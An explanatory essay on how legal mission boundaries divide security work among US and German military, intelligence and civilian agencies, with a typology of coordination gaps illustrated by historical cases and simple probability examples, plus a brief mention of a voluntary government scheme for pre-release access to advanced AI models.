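# Divided mandates of military, intelligence and civilian agencies, and the coordination gaps they leave in security policy and AI oversight

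## What is a mandate, and what is a coordination gap?

States divide security work among armed forces, intelligence services, and civilian agencies such as the police, customs and regulators. A body's *mandate* is the set of tasks and powers that law or a superior authority gives it. Most mandates come with *mission boundaries*, stated limits such as a ban on policing at home or a restriction to foreign targets. These limits protect citizens from soldiers and spies and let each body become good at one kind of work. But they can also leave a task unassigned, scatter facts that would be alarming if seen together, or lead one body to block or spoil another's work. A *coordination gap* is a harm or delay that comes from the way a state has divided tasks, facts or powers among its bodies, rather than from any one body's lack of skill. The term fits old problems in counter-terrorism and border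 control. It may also fit AI oversight in the United States, where an intelligence agency and several civilian agencies now share the work of checking the most capable AI models.

### The three families

The armed forces exist mainly to defend the country. *The Armed Forces* (2022), a short guide from DCAF, a Geneva foundation that advises states on governing their security services, explains that they differ from every other state organisation because they may use lethal force offensively and their members must accept military discipline and, if necessary, death in the line of duty. They also have secondary tasks at home, such as disaster relief, search and rescue, guarding infrastructure and helping the police with border control. In most of these, they supplement a civilian-run operation. The head of state or government usually holds supreme command, a defence ministry administers the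 forces and passes their advice to that leader, and parliament reviews the budget and often must authorise deployments. In a democracy, the armed forces may not choose their own missions. According to DCAF, domestic missions call for caution because they have often served as a pretext for interfering in politics, including through coups.

An intelligence service's job is to give the government credible information about threats. Some also hunt foreign spies, and some carry out covert action, meaning secret operations to influence conditions in another country. Intelligence services hold powers that ordinary agencies lack, such as intercepting private communications, so they also face strict limits. According to DCAF's *Intelligence Services*, they usually cannot arrest or detain anyone, and democracies usually forbid them to collect information about lawful political activity or about people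 who pose no threat. They answer to a minister or the head of government, and in well-run systems also to courts and parliamentary committees, though some details of sources and operations may stay hidden even from outside overseers.

When intelligence work identifies someone who should be arrested, officers from another body have to make the arrest. This handover is difficult because information that is good enough for a minister can be useless to a prosecutor. According to DCAF, security intelligence is forward-looking, is kept as secret as possible and has only to be a sound basis for action, while law enforcement intelligence concerns a past crime, must meet a court's standard of evidence and will face scrutiny at trial.

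Civilian agencies are the most varied group. Police forces keep order and investigate crimes, customs offices control goods, and regulators license and inspect private industry. Police and customs answer to ministries of the interior, justice or finance. Regulators seldom appear in lists of security bodies, but they matter wherever private companies own something dangerous, such as a reactor, an aircraft or an AI model. DCAF's *The Security Sector* (2022) adds the courts, which rule on the legality of warrants, searches and surveillance, and independent bodies such as audit offices and complaints authorities. A civilian agency generally may not search, seize or detain without a legal ground that a court can review, and a regulator has no authority over companies or activities that its statute leaves out.

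Countries divide agencies into these families differently, and the boundaries are unclear even on paper. DCAF counts border guards as part of the regular military in one guide but lists them with customs, separately from the armed forces, in another. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also works on cybersecurity, belongs to two families because it is an intelligence service inside the defence department.

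### What a mandate consists of

In practice, a working mandate has five parts: legal powers, a budget, staff with the right expertise, access to classified material, and a supervisor. A body that lacks one of them may be unable to carry out a task that the law assigns to it.

Legal powers are permissions to do what would otherwise be unlawful, such as opening someone else's container or listening to a telephone call. Expertise is just as specific. Navy crews know how to board a ship in bad weather and customs officers know what a false cargo declaration looks like, but neither group could quickly learn the other's skill.

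Budgets divide government bodies because parliaments approve money for stated purposes and check afterwards how it was spent. For *Managing Horizontal Government*, the political scientist B. Guy Peters (1998) interviewed senior civil servants in Canada, Britain and Australia about working across departments. One British official recalled that when departments began to mix money from different programmes, the Treasury fought every such scheme, "no matter how worthy the cause", complaining that it could no longer hold the departments to account.

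The supervisor is usually some mixture of ministers, courts and parliamentary committees. A supervisor can order a body to act, restrain it, or protect it from rivals. But a defence minister cannot give orders to customs officers, and a judge who approves wiretaps does not direct naval patrols. A dispute between two bodies therefore has to go to someone with authority over both, who may be a president or prime minister with little time for it.

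Access to classified material determines who may learn that a problem exists. Classified information is legally protected so that only approved people may see it. In the United States, Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Obama, 2009), sets three levels according to the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret.

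A security clearance is an official finding that a person is eligible to see classified material. It follows a background check, which is part of what the US government calls personnel vetting. RAND, a research organisation, cites the official description of vetting as the way the government makes sure it can trust the people who work for it or on its behalf. Congressional Research Service's *Security Clearance Process* (2023) stresses that a clearance confers eligibility, not access. To get access under the executive order, a person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know", a need for that particular information. Two officials with identical clearances may therefore be unable to read each other's files.

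Three further rules in the order affect how agencies share information. First, an agency that receives a classified document may by default pass it to another agency without asking the agency that produced it, provided the new readers meet the conditions for access. The originating agency can override this by marking the document as needing its prior consent. Second, unclassified items can become classified as a set if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone, so some of the people who supplied the items may not be allowed to see the result. Third, in an emergency, an agency head may disclose classified material, even if it is marked as needing consent, to people without clearance in order to meet an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. This exception is broad, but somebody has to recognise the emergency before using it, and that may require facts that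 different agencies have not yet shared.

### Four kinds of gap

A coordination gap is a narrower idea than most complaints about untidy government. Two agencies watching the same stretch of sea, for example, are not a coordination gap. GAO's *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), a manual from the US Congress's auditors, defines fragmentation as more than one agency working in the same broad area where the service could be improved. Overlap means similar goals, activities or beneficiaries, and duplication means the same activities, or the same services to the same people. These conditions can waste money, but GAO accepts that having several agencies in one field may be appropriate or even beneficial. The case for redundancy is fairly strong in security. Peters (2018) points out in *The challenge of policy coordination* that redundant intelligence sources and several sets of sensors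 raise the chance of detecting a real threat, and of recognizing a false alarm before anyone acts on it.

In an invented case, a freighter is on its way to a port. A navy patrol has logged it lying beside another vessel at night with its tracking transmitter off. The foreign intelligence service has an informant's report that a smuggling ring is moving machine parts for a weapons programme under a false description. The customs office has the cargo papers, which list one container of "pump spares" for a company founded six weeks ago. What goes wrong next depends on how the state has divided the work among these agencies.

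Suppose that the container never formally enters the country, because a crane moves it in the harbour to another ship, which then leaves. Customs inspects imports and exports, and treats goods in transit as another body's responsibility. The navy watches for threats to the coast, and the container does not pose one. The intelligence service reports on events abroad and employs no inspectors. Every official involved can correctly say that inspecting the container is outside their mandate. The inspection is an *unassigned task*, meaning work that no body regards as its own.

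Suppose instead that customs clearly has the power to open the container but no reason to choose it among thousands, because a young company and a dull cargo are not suspicious enough. The meeting at sea might have been a refuelling, and the informant named no ship. The three facts point to the container only in combination, and nobody combines them because the informant's report is Secret and carries its originator's restriction, the officers at the port have no clearance, and the patrol log went to naval headquarters. This kind of gap is *split information*. Peters observes that organisations hoard information because it is a source of power, and some do, but in this case everyone could have followed the rules and the information would still have been split.

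In another version, the three bodies have shared their information and agreed on a search at sea. The navy will supply the ship, customs the officers, and the intelligence service the report that justifies the search. Then the intelligence service withdraws because a trial might force it to disclose the report and expose the informant, or the navy's lawyers advise that sailors may not take part in what amounts to a police search. Either obstacle ends the plan, which needed all three bodies. This is *blocked joint action*, in which a shared project stops because one participant refuses or lacks legal permission to take part.

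Finally, in *conflicting action*, two bodies each use a power they hold, and one undoes or endangers the work of the other. The intelligence service may let the container through with a tracking device inside, to find out who is buying, while customs officers independently grow suspicious and seize it on the quay. Each decision is lawful and reasonable on its own, but the ring scatters and nobody learns who the buyer was. Peters gives a milder, real example of what he calls displacement. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the new US Department of Homeland Security announced that Americans would need passports to travel to Canada and Mexico, but failed to tell the State Department, which then had to issue millions of them.

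Peters borrows a distinction from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf that helps explain the last two kinds. Negative coordination means that agencies stay out of each other's way, and without it the result is conflicting action. Positive coordination means that they work together on a solution that serves everyone involved, which a blocked joint action prevents. Real events often mix the kinds. If customs seized the container because nobody had told its officers about the tracking device, split information caused the conflicting action, and a remedy that addressed only the clash would leave the cause in place.

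### Telling a gap from other failures

Many security failures have nothing to do with divided mandates. We can usually identify those that do by asking whether a single body with all the facts and all the powers would have acted differently. In each version of the freighter story, it would have. The transit cargo would have been within its remit, it would have considered the three facts together, it would have had no partner to refuse, and it would not have seized a container it was tracking itself.

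If one analyst has all three reports and files them unread, the failure is incompetence rather than a coordination gap, because a merged agency employing the same analyst would fail in the same way. Peters gives grounds for not assuming incompetence by default. Many of the problems his interviewees described arose because organisations worked from different policy premises and under different legal requirements, so each manager was trying to cooperate while obeying rules written for one agency alone.

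A lack of resources usually fails the test too. A port with one scanner and five thousand containers a day will miss things, and merging agencies would not give it another scanner. But if the navy has an idle scanner that its budget rules forbid it to lend, the port's shortage results from the division, because a single body could have used both machines.

A deliberate political choice not to act is different from a coordination gap. If ministers know everything about the freighter and let it through to save a trade agreement, a merged agency would receive the same instruction. The American rules on AI are a current example. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered several agencies in June 2026 to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to certain advanced models 30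 days before releasing them to anyone else. The order bars any use of its language to make such clearance compulsory. If a developer stays out of the scheme and releases a model that causes harm, a single AI agency working under the same order could not have compelled the developer to take part either. The missing power is therefore a policy choice that one may attack or defend on its merits. A coordination gap could still arise inside the voluntary scheme if the NSA and its civilian partners divide the work badly.

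This last distinction is less clear than it looks, because mission boundaries are also political choices. A parliament that keeps spies out of domestic policing has deliberately chosen a general rule, but it has not chosen to let this particular freighter through. When the rule contributes to a harm that nobody chose, the harm counts as a coordination gap, even if the rule is a good one. Answering yes to the test therefore identifies a cause without implying that the agencies should merge. DCAF warns that a single intelligence service, though easier to coordinate, risks putting too much power in one institution, and Peters argues that protecting individual rights may mean accepting some failures to integrate information.

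The "one body" in the question is also an idealisation, because a real merger can preserve the old divisions. Peters notes that the US Department of Defense has existed since 1947, yet its four services still keep their own cultures and do not always work well together. The comparison therefore has to be with a single body that actually holds the facts and powers together, rather than one that only groups the old offices under a new name.

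Hindsight is the harder problem. Once the machine parts have turned up in a weapons workshop, the three clues look obvious, and people forget the hundreds of other odd cargoes and night-time meetings from the same month. Applying the test fairly means giving the imaginary single body only the information officials had at the time, including everything irrelevant, and asking whether a competent person there would probably have opened the container, though sometimes the answer is only "perhaps".

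## Why are military, intelligence and civilian powers kept apart, and where are the limits written?

Most limits on security agencies come from the fear that soldiers will end up policing civilians, or that people who collect secrets will also gain the power to arrest. Under American law, Congress or the president may set these limits in four main ways: by denying an agency a function, barring a particular body from a kind of work, dividing authority by place and person, or dividing work by type of computer system. Each kind of limit becomes unclear in different situations.

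### Limits by function: the CIA and police work

Congress created the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in the National Security Act of 1947. The act gave it broad duties but "no police, subpoena, law-enforcement powers, or internal security functions". (A subpoena is a legal order to testify or hand over documents.) The ban is still in force, and the U.S. Code (2020) applies it to the agency's director in almost the same words.

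In 1975 a presidential commission under Vice President Nelson Rockefeller examined the CIA's activities inside the United States. According to the commission's *Legal Analysis*, Congress wrote the ban to stop the CIA from becoming a national secret police force and to protect the jurisdiction of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). But Congress did not define any of the ban's terms.

The commission therefore proposed a test of purpose. If the main aim of an activity is to prosecute crimes or guard against civil disorder, the CIA may not do it. If the aim is foreign intelligence or the agency's own security, the CIA may, within limits, even where a police force might do the same thing. Whether a file naming an American is lawful depends on why the agency compiled it and how it later used it. The commission also thought the CIA could give the police domestic information it came across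 in authorised foreign work, and that it had a duty to hand over evidence directly relevant to a criminal investigation, as in the Watergate case.

Outsiders have difficulty checking why a file was opened, because usually only the people who opened it know the reason. The lack of clear guidelines also hurt the CIA. The commission found that in some cases it had left the agency with no way to resist pressure to do things that later looked improper.

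### Limits by actor: the armed forces

A *posse comitatus* was the group of residents a sheriff could call out to help enforce the law. After the American Civil War, federal troops did some of this law enforcement in the defeated South, and Southern politicians wanted it stopped. The Posse Comitatus Act became law on 18 June 1878. *Notes on the Posse Comitatus Act* (Zdatny, 2026) summarises the act as generally preventing a president from using the military as a domestic police force.

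The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force* (2021), makes it a crime to wilfully use any part of those five services to execute the laws, unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorises it. The penalty is a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. The restriction depends on who carries out the task, so an official who sends soldiers to open a container may be committing a crime, even though a customs officer could open it as part of her job. The act does not cover the Coast Guard, which Congress has expressly given law enforcement functions, or National Guard troops, the states' part-time soldiers, while they serve under a governor.

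Most disputes concern military help to the police. The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* lists three situations in which courts have found violations: civilian officers make "direct active use" of military investigators, military involvement pervades the civilian officers' work, or the military uses its power to regulate or compel citizens. The act does not cover activities with a military purpose. Under these tests, a navy could probably log a freighter's position on an ordinary patrol and pass the log to customs without violating the act, but it probably could not search the same ship in harbour for smuggled goods.

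### The evidence for separation

The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry of 1975 and 1976 chaired by Frank Church, provided the best evidence of what these limits guard against. Its final report found that the CIA had opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters inside the United States between 1953 and 1973. In a separate programme, CHAOS, which looked for foreign influence on the anti-war movement, the agency indexed about 300,000 people and opened files on some 7,200 Americans. The NSA had obtained millions of private telegrams from three cable companies. Army intelligence had kept files on an estimated 100,000 Americans.

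The FBI, which was both a police force and a domestic intelligence service, secretly tried to disrupt political groups and discredit their leaders in a programme called COINTELPRO. It also sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he understood as a suggestion to kill himself. This is strong evidence against giving one agency both secret surveillance and police powers without outside control.

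There is much weaker evidence that a written ban is enough, since the CIA opened all those letters while the 1947 ban was in force. Under the ban, the CIA could not arrest anyone over what it read, but it passed copies of many letters to the FBI, which could make arrests. After the inquiry, Congress set up permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, required court orders for most national security wiretaps at home. Successive presidents also wrote rules for the agencies, and those Ronald Reagan signed in 1981 still apply in amended form.

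### Limits by place and person: Executive Order 12333

Under the White House's *Executive Order 12333* (1981), as President George W. Bush amended it in 2008, the FBI director coordinates the secret use of human sources inside the United States and the CIA director coordinates it abroad. The same split applies to counterintelligence, which is work against foreign spies and saboteurs.

Other rules depend on whom the information is about. An intelligence agency may collect, keep or pass on information about a "United States person" (roughly, a citizen, a permanent resident, or an American company or association) only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. The CIA also may not carry out electronic surveillance inside the United States except for training, testing and countermeasures. Only the FBI may search property there without consent, with narrow exceptions for military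 counterintelligence and for foreigners' belongings already in the CIA's possession.

The order allows a fair amount of cooperation. Unless another rule forbids it, intelligence agencies may take part in police investigations of foreign spying, terrorism and drug trafficking. They may lend specialised equipment or experts to any federal department, though the lending agency's chief lawyer must approve each loan of experts. They may also keep and pass on incidentally obtained information that points to a crime. So the order would not by itself stop an American intelligence service from telling customs about a suspicious freighter. Classification and fear for the informant would be more likely obstacles.

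Limits that depend on a person's identity and location work badly when an analyst has to choose a procedure before knowing who owns a telephone or which side of the border it is on. The order also did not settle how intelligence officers and criminal investigators inside the FBI could work together, which became a serious problem in the 1990s.

### Limits by type of system: the dispute over NSDD-145

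By the 1980s civilian agencies held large amounts of valuable data on poorly protected computers, and nobody agreed on who should set the rules for protecting it. In September 1984, Reagan gave most of the job to the NSA through National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). The directive made the NSA's director "national manager" for the security of government telecommunications and computers, with authority to review and approve all standards in the field. It covered classified systems and also systems holding unclassified information whose loss could harm national security, for the stated reason that such information can reveal secrets when combined.

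The National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, had been writing computer standards for the government. Under the directive, it could issue security standards only with the approval of a steering group on which the Secretary of Commerce had no seat. This was apparently deliberate, since *Computer Security Act of 1987*, a page by the privacy organisation EPIC, quotes an internal memo in which an NSA official wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive and so removed the bureau from the work.

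There was a decent case for the directive. GAO auditors had surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and found all of them vulnerable, and the NSA had expertise that the bureau lacked. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step. But GAO's witnesses also warned Congress that it might create confusion over who was in charge, because existing statutes already gave civilian bodies some of the same responsibilities. The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987), a report on the bill that settled the matter, records these exchanges.

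The dispute grew in October 1986, when the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) appeared under the name of John Poindexter, the president's national security adviser. Its broad definition of sensitive information included economic, financial, industrial and agricultural material. The bureau's deputy director, Raymond Kammer, told the House committee that the definition covered any data anyone would spend money on. Companies that sold access to news and legal databases feared restrictions on material that was already public. Poindexter's successor, Frank Carlucci, withdrew the policy in March 1987 after negotiating with the committees responsible for the bill.

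Congress passed the bill that December, and it became law in January 1988. Under the *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1988), the bureau writes the security standards for sensitive unclassified information in federal computers, and the Secretary of Commerce may make them binding. The bureau must draw on the NSA's technical guidelines, but only as far as it judges them suitable. The act excludes systems used for intelligence, military codes, command of forces, weapons and other direct military or intelligence missions, and systems that always run under the rules for classified information.

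The act left these excluded systems where they were rather than assigning them to the NSA. In 1990 a White House directive made the NSA's director their national manager. They are now called *national security systems*, which the U.S. Code's *Applicability to national security systems* (2023) defines by function. A federal system counts if its use involves intelligence activities, cryptology for national security, command and control of forces, or equipment that is integral to a weapon. NIST's glossary entry *national security system* also includes systems critical to the direct fulfilment of a military or intelligence mission, except routine administrative ones. The category therefore includes the computer that directs an army's artillery but excludes the army's ordinary payroll computer. Legislators have since written the same kind of exemption into AI laws for systems that serve defence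 or intelligence.

### Title 10 and Title 50

Numbered titles group federal statutes by subject. Title 10 covers the armed forces, and Title 50 covers a range of security matters, including the CIA's standing powers. Officials use the two numbers as shorthand for military and intelligence operations, but the law divides these less cleanly than the shorthand suggests.

The usual example is the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in Pakistan in May 2011. Navy SEALs from the military's Joint Special Operations Command carried it out, but Leon Panetta, then the director of the CIA, called it a "title 50" operation under his command in a television interview, while adding that an admiral had really been in charge of the raid. *Military-Intelligence Convergence and the Law of the Title 10/Title 50 Debate* (Chesney, 2012) explains that the label matters because a covert action needs the president's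 approval and the government must report it to the intelligence committees of Congress. Executive Order 12333 leaves "traditional" military activities out of its definition of covert action, so the same men could carry out the same kind of raid under military authority, and neither rule would necessarily apply.

The approval rules for unacknowledged military operations depend on timing. If the operation prepares for open fighting that has not yet begun, the president or the defence secretary must authorise it. If it supports fighting already under way, the law does not require authorisation from either of them, even when the target is in another country. Chesney also cites press reports suggesting that the military needed the host country's consent for lethal operations in Yemen and the CIA did not, which gave military units a reason to prefer acting under the CIA's authority.

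Wall (2011), a former legal adviser to US special operations forces, argues in *Demystifying the Title 10-Title 50 Debate* that the two titles support each other and that the defence secretary holds powers under both. Wall quotes Michael Hayden, who told senators in 2006 that what the military does under Title 10 and what the CIA does under Title 50 "may be indistinguishable to the naked eye". An officer paying an informant abroad could be acting under either title, depending on who gave the order and on what authority.

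### The German separation rule

Germany has a stricter version of the rule separating intelligence from policing, called the *Trennungsgebot*, or separation requirement. In April 1949 the American, British and French military governors wrote to the assembly drafting the West German constitution. They allowed the future federal government to set up an office to collect information on subversive activities against it, on condition that the office had no police authority. The Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, had combined intelligence work with police powers. German law still denies police powers to the domestic intelligence service and forbids attaching it to a police body. Lawyers disagree about whether the constitution requires this or only ordinary statutes do.

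The American ban of 1947 limits what an agency may do. In April 2013, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court went further and limited what agencies may tell each other, in a case about a counter-terrorism database that police forces and intelligence services had shared since 2007. The judges reasoned that intelligence services may collect widely and in secret, long before there is a concrete danger, partly because they cannot arrest anyone. Police can use force, so they need firmer grounds and must generally act in the open. If data flowed freely between the two, the police could act on information they had no right to gather themselves. The court derived a principle of informational separation from the individual's right to control personal data. Under this principle, the two sides may exchange such data only exceptionally, and using exchanged data for police operations requires a particularly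 weighty public interest.

The court nevertheless accepted the database in principle, because agencies mainly used it to find out who else held information on a suspect, which they could then request under the ordinary rules. It objected to particular provisions, including vague categories of supporters and the storage of data on people who had been in contact with a suspect without knowing of any link to terrorism. Parliament had until the end of 2014 to correct the law. The German judges thus dealt with data sharing between agencies, a problem that the American ban had left open when the CIA sent copies of private letters to the FBI. But this could do serious harm, since making the exchange of personal data exceptional makes it more likely that information stays split between agencies.

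### The case against rigid limits

Critics of rigid limits mostly accept that the CIA should not arrest people, but they complain that the limits waste expertise and discourage cooperation even where no citizen's rights are at risk. In the dispute over computer security, for example, the NSA's director, William Odom, told the House committee that the bill would have the bureau duplicate work his agency was already doing. Kammer replied that the two agencies complemented each other and had worked well together. Both may have been right, because the act created two sets of standards but also required the bureau to coordinate closely with the NSA.

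A more serious example comes from Iran. When the US military tried to rescue American hostages in Tehran in 1980, it depended on the CIA for intelligence and secret support on the ground, which the CIA largely failed to provide. According to Chesney, special operations officers concluded that no US organisation could provide such support. The episode is doubtful evidence against legal limits, though, because the CIA also had staffing and morale problems and had lost people and files when the embassy fell. The mission ended with a fatal accident at a staging area.

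Wall blames Congress's separate committees for treating military and intelligence powers as mutually exclusive, which he says makes officials nervous about working together just when they most need to. He wants Congress to reform its oversight and sees the defence secretary as the best person to lead operations against unconventional and cyber threats. Chesney agrees that the categories have become incoherent but worries more about operations that escape scrutiny. When the Senate intelligence committee tried in 2003 to extend its oversight to certain secret military operations, the Pentagon and the armed services committees defeated the attempt. Chesney would revive that attempt's reporting requirement but send the reports to the armed services committees instead.

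Wall is persuasive on the law, but if military and CIA operations really look the same on the ground, it is hard to see why only one of them should need the president's approval and a report to Congress. Overlapping powers are a reason to make the safeguards more alike. Neither the Tehran mission nor the dispute over computer standards justifies letting an intelligence service police citizens at home, which is what the Church Committee's evidence was about.

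### What the law forbids and what agencies think it forbids

Officials often say that they "can't" do something when no statute forbids it. Until recently, for example, the Posse Comitatus Act named only the Army and the Air Force. The Navy and the Marine Corps observed the limit anyway, partly because of their own administrative rules and partly because another statute required the defence secretary to issue regulations against direct participation in searches and arrests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018), a shorter edition of the earlier study, the act has had its greatest effect through the military's own compliance, and the armed forces have long avoided civilian work that they believe the act forbids.

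The CIA interpreted a 1973 law similarly broadly. It had trained some state and local police through a federal assistance programme until the law prohibited this. The agency concluded that Congress would also want it to stop training local police directly, so it stopped that too, and the Rockefeller Commission approved. Robert Gates, as defence secretary, reportedly insisted on high-level approval for lethal operations away from the battlefield even where the law did not require it. These were sensible precautions, and self-imposed limits are not always a sign of timidity.

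Other reasons for keeping these powers apart have less to do with rights. Wall says that many supposed "Title 10–Title 50 issues" are really worries about the military's reputation or about which agency will get the money. Military slang calls such protected programmes "rice bowls". Government lawyers probably also have an incentive to be cautious, because they may be called before a congressional committee if they wrongly permit an operation but seldom hear about it again if they wrongly forbid one. Agencies do sometimes overreach. On rare occasions, the CIA claimed that its duty to protect sources let it investigate any leak, even by people with no connection to the agency, and the Rockefeller Commission found no basis for this.

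Closing a coordination gap may require changing a legal limit, and who can do that depends on where the limit comes from. If navy lawyers refuse to let sailors search a freighter because a criminal statute forbids it, only the legislature can change the limit. If a departmental regulation forbids it, the defence secretary may be able to change the regulation within what the statute allows. If the lawyers are relying on a mission statement or on the navy's past practice, a written opinion from a more senior lawyer may be enough.

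## How does a division of mandates lead to a failure to act?

The law may forbid the navy to search a freighter in harbour and give customs officers every power they need to open its containers, yet the officers may still leave them shut. Political scientists, economists and lawyers have variously attributed such failures to what agencies want, the difficulty of sharing information, the number of bodies that have to agree, and the way politicians set up the agencies.

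### Refusing work

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued that agencies care less about growing than about autonomy, the freedom to pursue their central task with few rivals and little interference. Such an agency will sometimes turn down power. *Share and Share Alike* (Sales 2010) gives two American examples. For years the FBI resisted calls from Congress to take on drug investigations, because it preferred its traditional work of solving kidnappings and feared that an intractable problem would damage its reputation. The Army Corps of Engineers, which oversees navigable waterways, declined for many years to extend environmental protection to wetlands, despite fairly clear signals that Congress wanted it to. It lacked environmental expertise and did not want to divert resources from the waterways.

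A task can stay unassigned long after lawmakers have noticed it. For example, customs officials who have built their reputation on inspecting imports may see cargo in transit as extra work and a new way to fail, so they may read an ambiguous statute as not requiring them to inspect it.

Garicano and Rayo (2015), in *Why organizations fail*, reach a similar result without assuming any concern for reputation. People who divide their time between several tasks drift towards the one that is easiest to measure and reward, which is usually work they do alone. An FBI field agent, for instance, must choose between following leads in his own cases and working with others to find broad patterns that might prevent a terrorist attack, and solved cases are easier to count than attacks that never happened.

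### Fighting over work

Agencies can also cause a failure by wanting the same job. The best-known study of bargaining inside a government is Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), on the October 1962 confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Allison objected to the habit of explaining a government's actions as though one rational person had chosen them. Much of what a government does comes from organisations following existing routines. Much of the rest comes from bargaining between officials, whose priorities depend heavily on the posts they hold ("where you stand depends on where you sit"). Bargaining can produce a result that none of them intended.

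The discovery of the missiles is one of Allison's examples. On 4 October, a committee decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, where an agent's sighting and the layout of anti-aircraft sites had raised suspicions. The flight that found the missiles took place ten days later. In the meantime, the State Department, which feared the consequences of losing a plane, pressed for safer options such as drones. The Defense Department argued that a pilot who might be shot down should be an officer in uniform, which would give the job to the Air Force. The CIA answered that this was intelligence work and that its own U-2s were better at evading missiles. The Air Force won the argument on 9 October. Some intelligence officials believed that the Air Force then tried the flight in one of its own planes, which lost engine power. After further dispute, Air Force pilots trained on the CIA's aircraft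 and flew those.

Some of the delay came from a coordination gap, because a single body that owned the planes and employed the pilots would have avoided the quarrel between the CIA and the Air Force. But that body would still have had to weigh the diplomatic risk, and Allison admits that the details after 9 October are sketchy, so the rivalry's share of the ten-day delay is uncertain.

Rivalry can also produce conflicting action. Sales retells an episode from October 1942, when officers of the CIA's wartime predecessor broke into the Spanish embassy in Washington to copy a cipher tape. The FBI heard about it, and its director, J. Edgar Hoover, sent agents to arrest the officers. The agents drove up with lights and sirens on, which ended the operation.

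Allison concluded that "vigorous organizations are imperialistic", whereas Wilson thought agencies "more risk averse than imperialistic". Both could be right if agencies fight for work close to their central task and refuse work far from it. Aerial spying mattered a great deal to both the CIA and the Air Force, while drug cases were a distraction for the FBI. We can test this claim only if we can identify an agency's central task beforehand, rather than inferring it from what the agency fought for.

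Allison's wider theory has drawn much criticism. Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the models' internal logic in *Rethinking Allison's Models* and concluded that they needed substantial reformulation. The historian Barton Bernstein reviewed a revised edition of Allison's book. His review, *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that the book did not explain the crisis and left some of the old conceptual problems unsettled. The U-2 delay is still a useful example of bargaining, but it does not show that bargaining decides most of what governments do.

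### Adding up the clues

The officials in the U-2 dispute all knew what they disagreed about. When information is split among agencies, however, they may never discuss a problem because no official has seen enough to raise it.

Suppose one shipping container in 1,000 hides weapons parts, and two agencies each hold an independent clue about a particular container. Each clue multiplies the odds that the container hides parts by 20. The odds start at 1 to 999. Either clue alone raises them to 20 to 999, a probability of about 2%. Both together raise them to 400 to 999, or about 29%. If officials open a container only when the probability is at least 10%, neither agency will open this one based on its own clue, but a single agency with both clues would.

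The agencies could not easily solve the problem by acting on weaker evidence. Suppose each clue turns up for 60% of guilty containers and 3% of innocent ones, which gives the factor of 20. Among 100,000 containers, 100 of them guilty, one clue would flag about 3,060, of which 60 are guilty. An agency acting on that clue alone would open about fifty innocent containers for every guilty one. The two clues together would flag about 126, of which 36 are guilty.

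The gain disappears if the clues are not independent. If the customs officer is suspicious only because she heard the informant's story as gossip in the port, her clue is the same one the intelligence service already has.

Even when everyone passes reports upwards, the way an organisation groups its staff can determine whether clues lead to a warning. *Implementing Change* (Zegart, 2011) takes an example from later work by Bendor and Hammond. Nine analysts, three in each of three bureaus, report whether terrorist activity is increasing in their own areas. A bureau chief alerts the agency's director if at least two of the bureau's analysts say yes, and the director warns the president if at least two of the three chiefs raise an alert.

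| Groups watched | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliated with al-Qaeda | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Affiliated with Iran | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unaffiliated | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Given the same analysts' answers and the same rules, whether the president gets a warning depends on how the bureaus are divided. If each bureau covers a region, only the chief for region A raises an alert, and the president gets no warning. If each bureau covers a type of group, the chiefs for al-Qaeda and for Iran both raise alerts, and the president gets a warning.

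Another of their examples shows the risk of sharing conclusions without the figures behind them. In one bureau's files, 10 of 50 al-Qaeda affiliates and none of 10 Iranian affiliates are planning attacks. In another bureau's files, all 10 al-Qaeda affiliates and 40 of 50 Iranian affiliates are. Each bureau correctly reports that the al-Qaeda affiliates it watches are more likely to attack. But the combined totals are 20 of 60 for al-Qaeda and 40 of 60 for Iran, so the two bureaus would agree on a conclusion that is wrong for the affiliates as a whole.

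### Reasons to withhold

Sometimes agencies or their staff withhold information even though they suspect that others could use it. Garicano and Posner (2005), in *Intelligence Failures*, apply the economics of organisations to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and to the mistaken belief that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. According to *The Organizational Design of Intelligence Failures* (McKee, 2008), which disputes their conclusions, Garicano and Posner argue that agencies and their staff compete for advancement and therefore oversell their information, cooperate less than they should, and delay reports to keep a monopoly on them.

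Sales attributes agencies' reluctance to share information partly to their competition for influence over the president. This influence is close to zero-sum, since attention paid to one agency leaves less for the others. A private company will accept a trade that makes it richer even if its partner gains more, but on this reasoning the CIA should swap information with the FBI only if it expects to gain more than the FBI does. It cannot judge this in advance, because it does not know what the FBI has or what its own files would be worth to the FBI, so cautious officials decline. Sharing also alerts a rival to an operation that it might try to take over.

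An agency's interest in sharing information can differ from the state's. Suppose a report has a 10% chance of mattering to another agency. If it does matter, sharing it is worth 100 to the state but only 20 to the agency that shares it, because the recipient gets most of the credit. Sharing also takes staff time and puts sources at risk, a loss of 5 to both the state and the agency whether or not the report matters. The state's expected gain is 10, so it benefits from sharing. The agency's expected gain is only 2, so it withholds the report.

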